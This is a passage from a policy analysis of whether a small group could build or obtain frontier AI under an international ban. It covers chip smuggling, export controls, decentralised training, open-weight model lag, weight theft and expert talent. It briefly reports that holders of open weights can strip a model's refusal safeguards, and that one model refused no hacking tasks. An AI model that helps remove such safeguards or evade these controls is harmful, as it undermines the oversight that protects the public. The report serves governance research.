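Even a rich newcomer would struggle to get a place in this supply chain. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025.

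Sam Zeloof, an American hobbyist, made working circuits in his parents' garage while still at school. His first, in 2018, had six transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work, and one he finished in 2021 had a hundred. An H100 has 80 billion. Zeloof would have to double his count about thirty more times to match it, and the chip industry took more than half a century to do that.

A cult with $50 million has no chance of making its own AI chips when even Huawei, one of China's largest technology companies, is far behind Nvidia. American export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it has its chips made through a separate supply chain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

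New chips are an unusually good chokepoint. Barnett thinks a simpler way of making chips is unlikely to emerge in the near term, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Governments would find it much harder to track chips that companies have already sold.

### Twenty million chips' worth already sold

Chip companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and the end of 2025, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. Its *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that shipments of Google's own chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If total sales have kept to the 2.5-fold trend, the stock will be around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

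Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter. Of the computing power sold since 2022, 72% is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

An inspector could therefore account for most of the world's AI chips by visiting five companies. But a small group would need very few chips. A thousand H100s are one part in 20,000 of the stock at the end of 2025, and nobody has a complete list of who owns the chips outside those five companies. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a significant minority of the total belongs to "Other" customers, who are not large cloud companies, leading AI developers or Chinese buyers. Inspectors enforcing a ban would probably have the most trouble finding chips held by the companies and universities in that category.

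### Buying, renting and reusing

Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022, so a thousand would have cost about $34 million, not counting servers, cables and a building. That is most or all of what the richest small group could spend. A purchase of that size also leaves records with the seller, the server maker and the shipping company. When a Chinese appliance company ordered 2,400 chips for $120 million, Nvidia insisted on sending staff to check the installation.

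Such records can show that chips are missing but not where they went. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. No court has ruled on what happened to the other 50,000, and some or all of them may have an innocent explanation.

Renting is much cheaper, and an estimated 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents are available for commercial rent, according to the May 2026 analysis. But the cloud company keeps control of the machines, bills the customer and measures how heavily the customer uses them. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate computing power, said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that cloud companies know very well who rents large amounts. Some companies don't verify their customers'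 identities, though. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) complained in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that work on identity checks and on monitoring what customers run was moving too slowly.

A ban like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would make renting chips harder than buying them. Any cluster big enough to be worth renting would have to be in a registered facility, where inspectors would watch for forbidden training. These rules would not cover chips rented in a country outside the agreement.

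Older chips are harder to track. Leading companies replace theirs quickly. Epoch AI found that, for leading designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. The hardware generally lasts several years, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* assumes that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. A second-hand sale between private parties may leave no record beyond an invoice.

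The buyer has to accept weaker chips. It takes about 3,200 of Nvidia's A100s, which date from 2020, to match the rated speed of a thousand H100s. The A100s also use more electricity for the same work, which costs money and makes a site easier to notice. These drawbacks will matter less as newer chips reach the second-hand market. By 2029 the H100s and their successors that companies bought in 2025 will be as old as the A100 was in 2024, and there are far more of them. A ban that stopped production would shrink the supply in the long run, because the remaining chips would gradually wear out, though experts disagree about how long AI chips last.

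### How well have American export controls held?

US controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China are the best available test of whether a government can keep AI chips away from people who want them. The United States introduced the controls in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and later that year it partly relaxed them.

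Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates, giving more weight to the first. That one added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each one handled, which gave about 700,000.

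The agreement between them is only moderately strong evidence, because some of the same chips appear in both sets of reports and the second method relies heavily on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That study estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The largest unknown is how much smuggling the authorities detect. Epoch AI's best guess is about a quarter, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

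Customs data also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from one trading partner in 2024 and 2025, while that country recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though countries' trade figures often differ for other reasons.

The controls limited how many chips China got but did not keep them out. China has about a tenth of the computing power sold since 2022, including chips it makes itself, although its companies want to buy more. That may count as a success for a government trying to hold back a rival's whole industry. But the 3% that leaked is still 660 times what a small group would need for a thousand-chip cluster.

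### Prosecutions and new rules

The biggest criminal case involves Super Micro, an American company that builds AI servers. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with it, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). One of them, a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

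The indictment says that $510 million worth of those servers reached China in April and May 2025, and suggests that at least half of the $2.5 billion total did. Epoch AI converts the full total into about 80,000 chips. Other cases are much smaller. In one, 1,776 H100s reached China, according to a plea deal. The smallest on the list involved a college student and six chips.

These cases show that prosecutors can reconstruct a large scheme from its paperwork, but doing so takes a long time. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, nearly two and a half years before the charges. Long prison sentences might still deter a small group, but charges that took as long would come well after the group had finished its model and perhaps published it.

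Until recently, American rules mostly covered the physical movement of chips, and Chinese companies could generally rent chips in other countries. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences to send chips to five more countries, four of them in Southeast Asia, unless the buyer is American-owned. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) says the rule is likely to hurt Chinese companies that train models in foreign data centres.

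The meaning of "significant" suggests what regulators currently think is worth watching. 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, a Korean news report, puts the threshold at a "total processing performance" of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, nearly fifty times the size of the cluster that Scher and colleagues want governments to register. The rule also considers nothing about the customer except nationality, so it would not stop a cult in the United States from renting ten thousand H100s.

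Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for checking whether they have ended up where they should not be. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company statements and signals from the chip. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course the company could do it.

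In November, senators were considering the bill and two others on chip security for the annual defence act, whose final text was due in December. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version passed by a House committee in March provides for "periodic" inspections instead of surprise ones and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the first requirements. Rehman admits to having no legal training, but the objection seems fair, since surprise is standard practice in nuclear inspections.

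A bigger gap for a ban is that the committee's text covers only chips sent to foreign countries or moved within them. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, where the tracking requirement would not apply. A ban on advanced AI would need a law that required tracking chips domestically as well, and some way to deal with the tens of millions sold before the tracking mechanism existed.

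### Would smugglers serve a small buyer?

Smugglers can move 660,000 H100-equivalents past the American government, which suggests that a small group could get a thousand. The evidence partly supports this, because some of the trade is in quantities that suit a small buyer. Reporters from The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times each found several dozen sellers of restricted chips in China in 2024, many of whom handled only dozens of chips at a time. One seller said that companies ordered 200 or 300 from him at once.

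However, a ban might remove the conditions those sellers operate under. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise and customers can complain if the goods don't work. Many buyers are companies with large budgets and lawful uses for the chips, and their demand keeps the brokers in business. If China helped to lead a ban, as Scher and colleagues propose, buying and selling the chips there would both be crimes. Few dealers would then advertise to strangers, and police would pose as buyers to catch those who did.

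Price would also be a problem. In three of the deals Epoch AI lists, smuggled chips sold for about $50,000 each, apparently including the servers. At that rate, a thousand would cost $50 million, which would leave even a wealthy cult with little for electricity, staff or failed experiments. Sellers who faced prison in every country would presumably charge more.

On the other hand, a ban on training would still leave many chips in legal use that a group could steal. The draft agreement allows companies to keep running existing models, so data centres would still use millions of chips, and technicians would keep replacing and discarding them. Methamphetamine makers had a similar advantage for years, when they could buy their ingredient as cold medicine. The smuggling record suggests that even a powerful government trying to keep track of the chips would normally lose track of a few percent.

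Almost any determined group could probably get sixteen H100s, which the draft would let it own anyway. A rich and patient group might collect a few hundred older ones. A thousand seems possible for a group that started buying before the ban, but unlikely for one that started afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that leading AI developers were each using between 600,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, far more than any small group could get.

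### Training over the internet

Several startups avoid the need for a large cluster by using decentralised training, in which models are trained on computers in many places connected by ordinary internet links. They do this openly, and some hope that volunteers will one day rival the big companies.

In an ordinary data centre, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and train it on different data. After every batch they exchange the changes they have made to the weights, so that all the copies stay the same. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the example of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights of 32 bits each. At 60 million bits a second, sending and receiving one full set of changes would take:

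2 × 671 billion × 32 ÷ 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

The training run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last some 5,000 years.

Researchers have found two main ways to reduce the traffic. One is to let each computer train separately for many steps before it shares the combined result. A method called DiLoCo does this for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. The other is to compress the updates by rounding the numbers or sending only the most important changes.

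Both methods make training less efficient. Training with eight participants instead of one produces a model about as good as a normal run with two thirds of the compute. If that trend continued to 10,000 participants, they would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train the same model. Kryś and colleagues write that these methods change how people can use computing power without reducing how much they need.

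The best-known example is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that the startup Prime Intellect trained on computers on several continents. The computers worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. The run used 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The model scored about the same on standard tests as a Chinese model with 1.5 billion weights that had used a similar amount of compute, so the method wasted little compute, but the result was unremarkable.

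In December 2025 the largest decentralised training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Their scale had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI thought this unlikely before the end of the decade, because the projects would have to persuade enough people to contribute chips. The largest volunteer computing project, which simulated proteins for medical research, could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days at its peak.

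The largest network then active, Covenant AI's Templar, was training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Training a model of that size on a trillion word fragments, as many as INTELLECT-1 was trained on, would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The whole network did about as much useful work as 2,000 H100s in one building. At that speed, it could reach the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks.

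The forecast that decentralised training will not catch up assumes that the frontier keeps moving. If a ban froze the frontier, decentralised projects could close a thousandfold gap in a little over two years by continuing to grow 20-fold a year, but they almost certainly would not keep up that pace. Startups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, and investors would leave if the work became a crime, as would many volunteers. Anyone who recruits strangers over the internet also has to tell them what the project is doing, which suits dissidents who want publicity but would not work for a cult that needs secrecy.

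Barnett warns that decentralised training could still weaken limits on cluster size. Governments could respond by lowering those limits or capping the memory an unregistered cluster may have.

Reinforcement learning may suit scattered computers better than pretraining does, because most of the work is generating and scoring attempts, which each machine can do alone. Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributing machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2. The company started from an existing open-weight model with 32 billion weights, and Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which the new version seemed to do worse than the original.

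## Could a small group start from a model that already exists?

Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 from a model that another company had trained, and a small group could do the same under a ban. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can then run on only a few. Its weights are a file, so a copy works as well as the original.

A group that downloads a model avoids paying for the data, the failed experiments and the final training run, but it still needs enough memory to hold the weights. According to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI models, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI takes up 1.03 terabytes, and the later K2 Thinking 594 gigabytes. The later model is probably smaller because Moonshot stored each weight in fewer bits. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen would hold the first model and eight the second, with a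 little left for working space. Either model would fit on the sixteen H100s that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow outside registered facilities.

Newer models are bigger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Storing it at half a byte per weight would take eighteen H100s, slightly more than the draft allows. But Nvidia's H200 does the same number of operations a second and has more memory, 141 gigabytes, so about a dozen H200s would be enough. So a limit that counts only computing power would not stop a group from running such a model.

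### How far do open models trail closed ones?

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind closed models. For each open model, Raschka found the first day the public could use a closed model with the same score on an index of many tests, then counted the days since. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

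In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) had extended a trend line on a related index and found that the lag would reach zero on the same day as Raschka's calculation. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed just under five months.

The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking and defence skills. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

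The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested slightly older models that summer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of leading open-weight models on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Other estimates appear in Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and the research listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

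| What the tests covered | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open model | December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| Length of task a model can finish | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
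| Cybersecurity | Summer 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

### Models that fit on one graphics card

Most hobbyists cannot afford a dozen data-centre chips. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a top gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. A Qwen model with about 30 billion weights, released in July 2025, scored 53 on a general index, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 less than eight months before. But on a test of hard science questions, the Qwen model got 71% and o1 got 75%.

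Epoch AI's list of research had no newer figure by late October 2026, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The best open-weight models now have trillions of weights, about a hundred times as many as those small models had, so they don't help someone with one card. But small models have improved too. Hobbyists now run Qwen 3.8 27B, released in 2026, on the same gaming card, though Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* found that software problems severely limited its performance.

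Compression also lets larger models run on cheaper cards. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, tested a version of the same model compressed to 7.2 gigabytes, which would fit on an RTX 3060 card that sells second-hand for about $300. It produced text 1.8 times as fast as a less compressed version, but got 12 of 47 test items right, compared with 19 for the less compressed one. This was one hobbyist's small test, so it only hints that compression reduces a model's ability.

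A lag of about a year is a reasonable guess for the end of 2026. The lag for open-weight models of all sizes grew from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, and there is no clear sign that the small models did better.

### Why the practical gap may be wider

Developers can train a model to score high on well-known tests without making it equally good at other work. Epoch AI thinks this is more common among small open models, so their real lag may be longer than measured.

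Epoch AI's researchers also gave six models eleven tasks from their own jobs, such as drafting short reports and building data tools. According to Mantell and Stewart, none of the models reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding, but the open-weight models struggled even with those.

Long tasks may be another weakness. On short cybersecurity problems, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched only a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

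The comparisons also leave out models that closed developers have not released. Edwards and Emberson say this makes the gap look smaller than it is, and Raschka gives a similar warning.

A ban, however, is meant to limit what models can do, regardless of how much better the newest one is. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it was also strong at building such attacks. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's index supports their finding, with GLM-5.3 only five points below Mythos Preview. Limiting access to Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of about four months.

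### What can a group do with a downloaded model?

Running the model is the simplest option. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated network attack, using 100 million word fragments, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models. A small team at Epoch AI got much more serious results with GLM-5.3, which produced working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser at a computing cost of roughly $1,000 per version (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*).

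A group can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further for a particular task. In January 2025 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, spent less than $30 teaching a model with 3 billion weights to solve a type of number puzzle by trial and error. The next month another Berkeley team spent about $4,500 on a model half that size. Its score on a difficult school mathematics contest rose from 29% to 43%, just above that of OpenAI's o1-preview. Both models improved only in a narrow area, and neither became a good general assistant.

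To improve a large model across many subjects, a group has to continue training it on a much bigger scale. Prime Intellect did this for INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025. It started from a Z.ai model with 106 billion weights and used 512 H200s for about two months. The startup reported better scores in mathematics and coding than Z.ai's own finished version of the same model. That chip time would cost about $2 million at the H100 rental price from October 2026, and H200s usually cost more. A cult or a well-funded startup could pay that, but the work would probably break the draft agreement's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training, since the chips would have passed it using even 4% of their capacity.

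Distilling a stronger model can be cheap. In early 2025 a team from Stanford and other institutions made s1-32B by training a Qwen model on 1,000 worked answers from one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost about $20 to rent today. s1-32B scored about 60% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 47% for the original Qwen model. When the team used answers from the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 instead, the score rose to about 64%.

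The $20 does not include the failed experiments or the far larger sum Alibaba had spent on the original Qwen model. A thousand examples probably taught the model to make better use of knowledge it already had. If a ban ended public access to the best models, a small group could copy only from open-weight ones or from answers it had saved earlier.

The s1 run used roughly 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the draft's reporting threshold. Inspectors watching for large training runs would not notice it.

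Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can remove these safeguards. The developer cannot monitor a private copy, block its user or withdraw it. Some open-weight models refuse very little to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in one evaluation.

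### Stealing the weights of a closed model

A group that stole a leading closed model would get frontier capabilities without any lag. The best-known leaks of model weights came from people who already had access. In early 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take it down, but it continued to circulate. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked one of Mistral's models.

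In 2023 an outside hacker also got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read discussions of its technology, but reportedly did not reach the systems where the company kept its models. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking hundreds of confidential files about chips and data centres. These incidents suggest that stealing other secrets is easier than stealing model weights, though a company might not notice a theft or might choose not to publicise it.

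RAND, an American research institute, assessed the threat in a 2024 report on securing model weights. It sorted attackers into five levels by the resources behind an operation:

| Level | Roughly who and how much |
|---|---|
| 1 | One capable amateur, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A hundred professionals, a year, $10 million |
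| 5 | A thousand professionals, several years, $1 billion |

The two highest levels describe government operations. A rich cult could match the fourth level's budget but would struggle to find a hundred experienced hackers, so the third level is a more realistic limit for a small group. That level also includes criminal gangs and company insiders.

Companies have started to design their security against such attackers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new protections should stop most criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. It did not claim they would stop sophisticated insiders or a government that singled the company out. One measure limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, which makes a file of hundreds of gigabytes harder to send out unnoticed. These were the company's own claims, and protection at other developers is harder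 to judge.

For most small groups, theft therefore looks much less promising than downloading. A sympathetic employee would change this, just as followers in the police and army helped the Aum cult. Better hacking models may also let a small team do work that used to need a large one. AISI's tests do not establish how much these models would help, because the simulated networks had no active defenders.

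Under the draft agreement, companies could keep running their existing models, and the weights would stay on many computers. But the companies would probably have fewer customers and employees with access, and governments would have more reason to guard the facilities.

### What could a ban do after a release?

Governments could still stop further releases of open-weight models. Those already released would remain in circulation, but small groups would no longer get a better starting point every few months. At the current lag, a government that waited until a closed model alarmed it would have about three to seven months to stop releases before an open-weight model caught up.

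China would have to take part in a ban on open-weight models, because the leading ones are Chinese. Their developers have commercial reasons to resist. Scientific American points out that giving away Kimi K3 lets Moonshot spread it far beyond its own computers and compete better with American companies. According to Mozilla, politicians in the United States considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

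Limits on hosting would mainly affect casual users. Hugging Face offered more than two million public models by 2025 (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Officials could order it to delete the banned ones and order cloud companies not to run them. Anyone who learned of a model later would have more trouble finding a copy, but people who already had one could keep using it or pass it on, much as readers did with samizdat.

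Controls on hardware would be more effective against the largest models. A group cannot run Kimi K3 at a useful speed without a rack of expensive chips, so a limit on total memory would work better than one on operations per second. But a control strict enough to stop a group from running models with 30 billion weights would have to cover ordinary gaming cards, which millions of people own.

Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, help to build another model that could, or do either after modification. If only a few people had received the weights, the authorities might be able to stop them from spreading, but could hardly verify that no one had made another copy. Even a developer that destroyed an unreleased model would have difficulty proving it,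 because training leaves copies on many machines. Barnett therefore argues that governments should prevent anyone from training such models.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models can reduce safety. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so they need open-weight ones to avoid depending on foreign companies. If governments cut off access without offering an alternative, Gomes expects users to move to informal channels and to suppliers in other countries, where officials see less of what users do. Open weights also benefit safety directly, since some research requires access to them, as AISI notes.

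Gomes offers suggestive evidence for this displacement, including chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. But breaking an employer's rule is very different from risking twenty years in prison. The argument is also weaker against the worldwide restrictions Barnett has in mind than against a ban in one country, where users can get models from abroad.

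The two agree that hardware is important. Gomes would let model weights circulate widely and require chips to report what they are running. But the chips already sold have no reporting mechanism, so a dangerous model could still run on them unreported.

Much of the disagreement depends on which models are meant. Barnett's plan would let people keep running today's models, on the view that they are not catastrophically dangerous, and those are the models whose benefits Gomes describes. A government would have to decide when a new model had become that dangerous, and Barnett admits that nobody knows how to measure this in advance. The government could delay a release and permit it later, but it could not recall a released model that turned out to be more dangerous than its tests had suggested.

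## Would a small group have the people and the know-how?

A group can run a downloaded model without knowing how its developers made it. But greatly improving the model or training a new one takes people with the right experience, and a ban would make them hard to hire.

### How many people can advance frontier AI?

Scher and colleagues estimate that governments would have to track anywhere from under 150 to tens of millions of researchers, depending on how much skill someone needs to be counted.

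| Who counts | Estimated number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People fit to build a frontier model with a huge budget | Under 150 | One laboratory head's guess |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models |
| People at the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Staff of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts |
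| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of a model-sharing site, students on a popular course |

The lowest figure comes from David Luan, then head of an AI laboratory at Amazon, who was asked in 2025 how many people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute", a stricter test than whether someone could do the work. The estimate of 5,000 is based on lists of names that six developers published with their models, from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. The lists total 2,708 names, and Scher's team nearly doubled that to allow for companies that publish no list. Some of the people listed probably did routine work, which would make 5,000 too high. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that staff numbers at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, so the figure may already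 be too low. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) settles on tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure.

Scher also guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. If the same share of researchers kept working, 50 to 500 of the 5,000 would remain. Fifty experienced researchers would be plenty for one small group, but they would live in different countries and have good reason to distrust a stranger offering illegal work. A cult would probably have to find its expert among its own followers, as Aum found its chemist. Dissidents might recruit more easily, since some researchers would share their view of the law.

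### The work that papers leave out

Tacit knowledge matters in AI as it does in weapons work, including knowledge of how to keep a large training run going. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, a model it had trained on 992 A100 chips, about as many as a rich group might hope to collect. Over two months, hardware faults forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and swap out more than a hundred machines. When the model's error shot up, as it did at times, they went back to a saved copy and resumed training with smaller adjustments to the weights.

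Google's engineers saw about twenty such jumps while training PaLM, a larger model. They restarted from about a hundred steps before each jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. This worked, but they couldn't fully explain the jumps, because the same batches did no harm when fed to the model at a different point in training.

Hardware trouble grows with the number of chips. When Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on a thousand H100s would be interrupted about every two days, and a run on sixteen about every four months. A small group would therefore need less skill at dealing with hardware trouble than a frontier company does.

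Mistakes in the data are harder to notice because they rarely stop the run. Developers have to choose sources, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind of text to include. They publish little about how they do this. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Athanor* that reports usually give the final recipe and omit the search that led to it. Readers therefore don't learn which alternatives failed.

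Developers also have to judge which results from small experiments will hold at larger scale. Scher cites a 2025 interview in which Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google discussed how often ideas do well in small tests and badly in large ones. Yi Tay, who left Google to help found the startup Reka, wrote in 2024 that Reka could not afford to test ideas systematically at several sizes, as big companies do. Instead, it took a chance on a few ambitious runs, guided by intuition from earlier work, and they turned out well. Experience can apparently replace some experiments, but Tay had gained his using Google's computers.

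### Do small teams suffice?

People who think a small team is enough often point to DeepSeek. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but if it is right, the training run would have cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour.

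But the paper on DeepSeek's model has 199 authors, and the hedge fund behind the company had already bought about 10,000 A100 chips. The $5.6 million covers only the final training run. If that run took the same share of computing spending as at the three companies for which estimates exist, DeepSeek would have spent $25 million to $58 million on computing in total. That is at or beyond the limit of what a small group could spend.

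DeepSeek also borrowed most of its methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 to their origins and found that DeepSeek had developed five of them. That share is probably an overestimate, because companies tend to cite their own work.

Prime Intellect is closer to the size of a small group. The technical report on INTELLECT-1, the model it trained from scratch, has about a dozen authors, some of them from other organisations. Scher describes the startup, along with OpenAI and DeepSeek, as highly competent. But INTELLECT-1 was unremarkable, and the company built its much stronger INTELLECT-3 from a model that Z.ai had already trained.

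The smallest of these teams had eight people, from ByteDance and three American universities. In October 2026 Zhou and colleagues reported that four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight chips, had further trained a small Qwen model without advice from anyone. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided what to try next. After 104 hours, the model's average score on six kinds of task had risen from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the Qwen developers' own finished version. On a second set of tests that the agents did not know about, their model scored 48.2 and the developers' version scored 47.9. These margins are too small to show that the agents did better, but matching the developers for about $12,000 is impressive. That figure excludes the cost of building the system and of the earlier trials the team used to improve it.

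| Team | People | Chip-hours | What it inherited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V3 | 199 authors | 2.8 million | 12 of 17 traced methods | Competitive general model |
| Prime Intellect, INTELLECT-3 | Small startup | About 0.7 million | A trained model with 106 billion weights | Better maths and coding than the developer's version |
| Zhou and colleagues | 8 authors, 4 AI agents | About 3,300 | A trained model with 4 billion weights, public data, closed AI agents | Good small model, far from the frontier |

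Of the three, only DeepSeek trained a competitive general model from scratch. The other two started with a model that somebody else had paid to train, and they show that a few people can do a lot that way.

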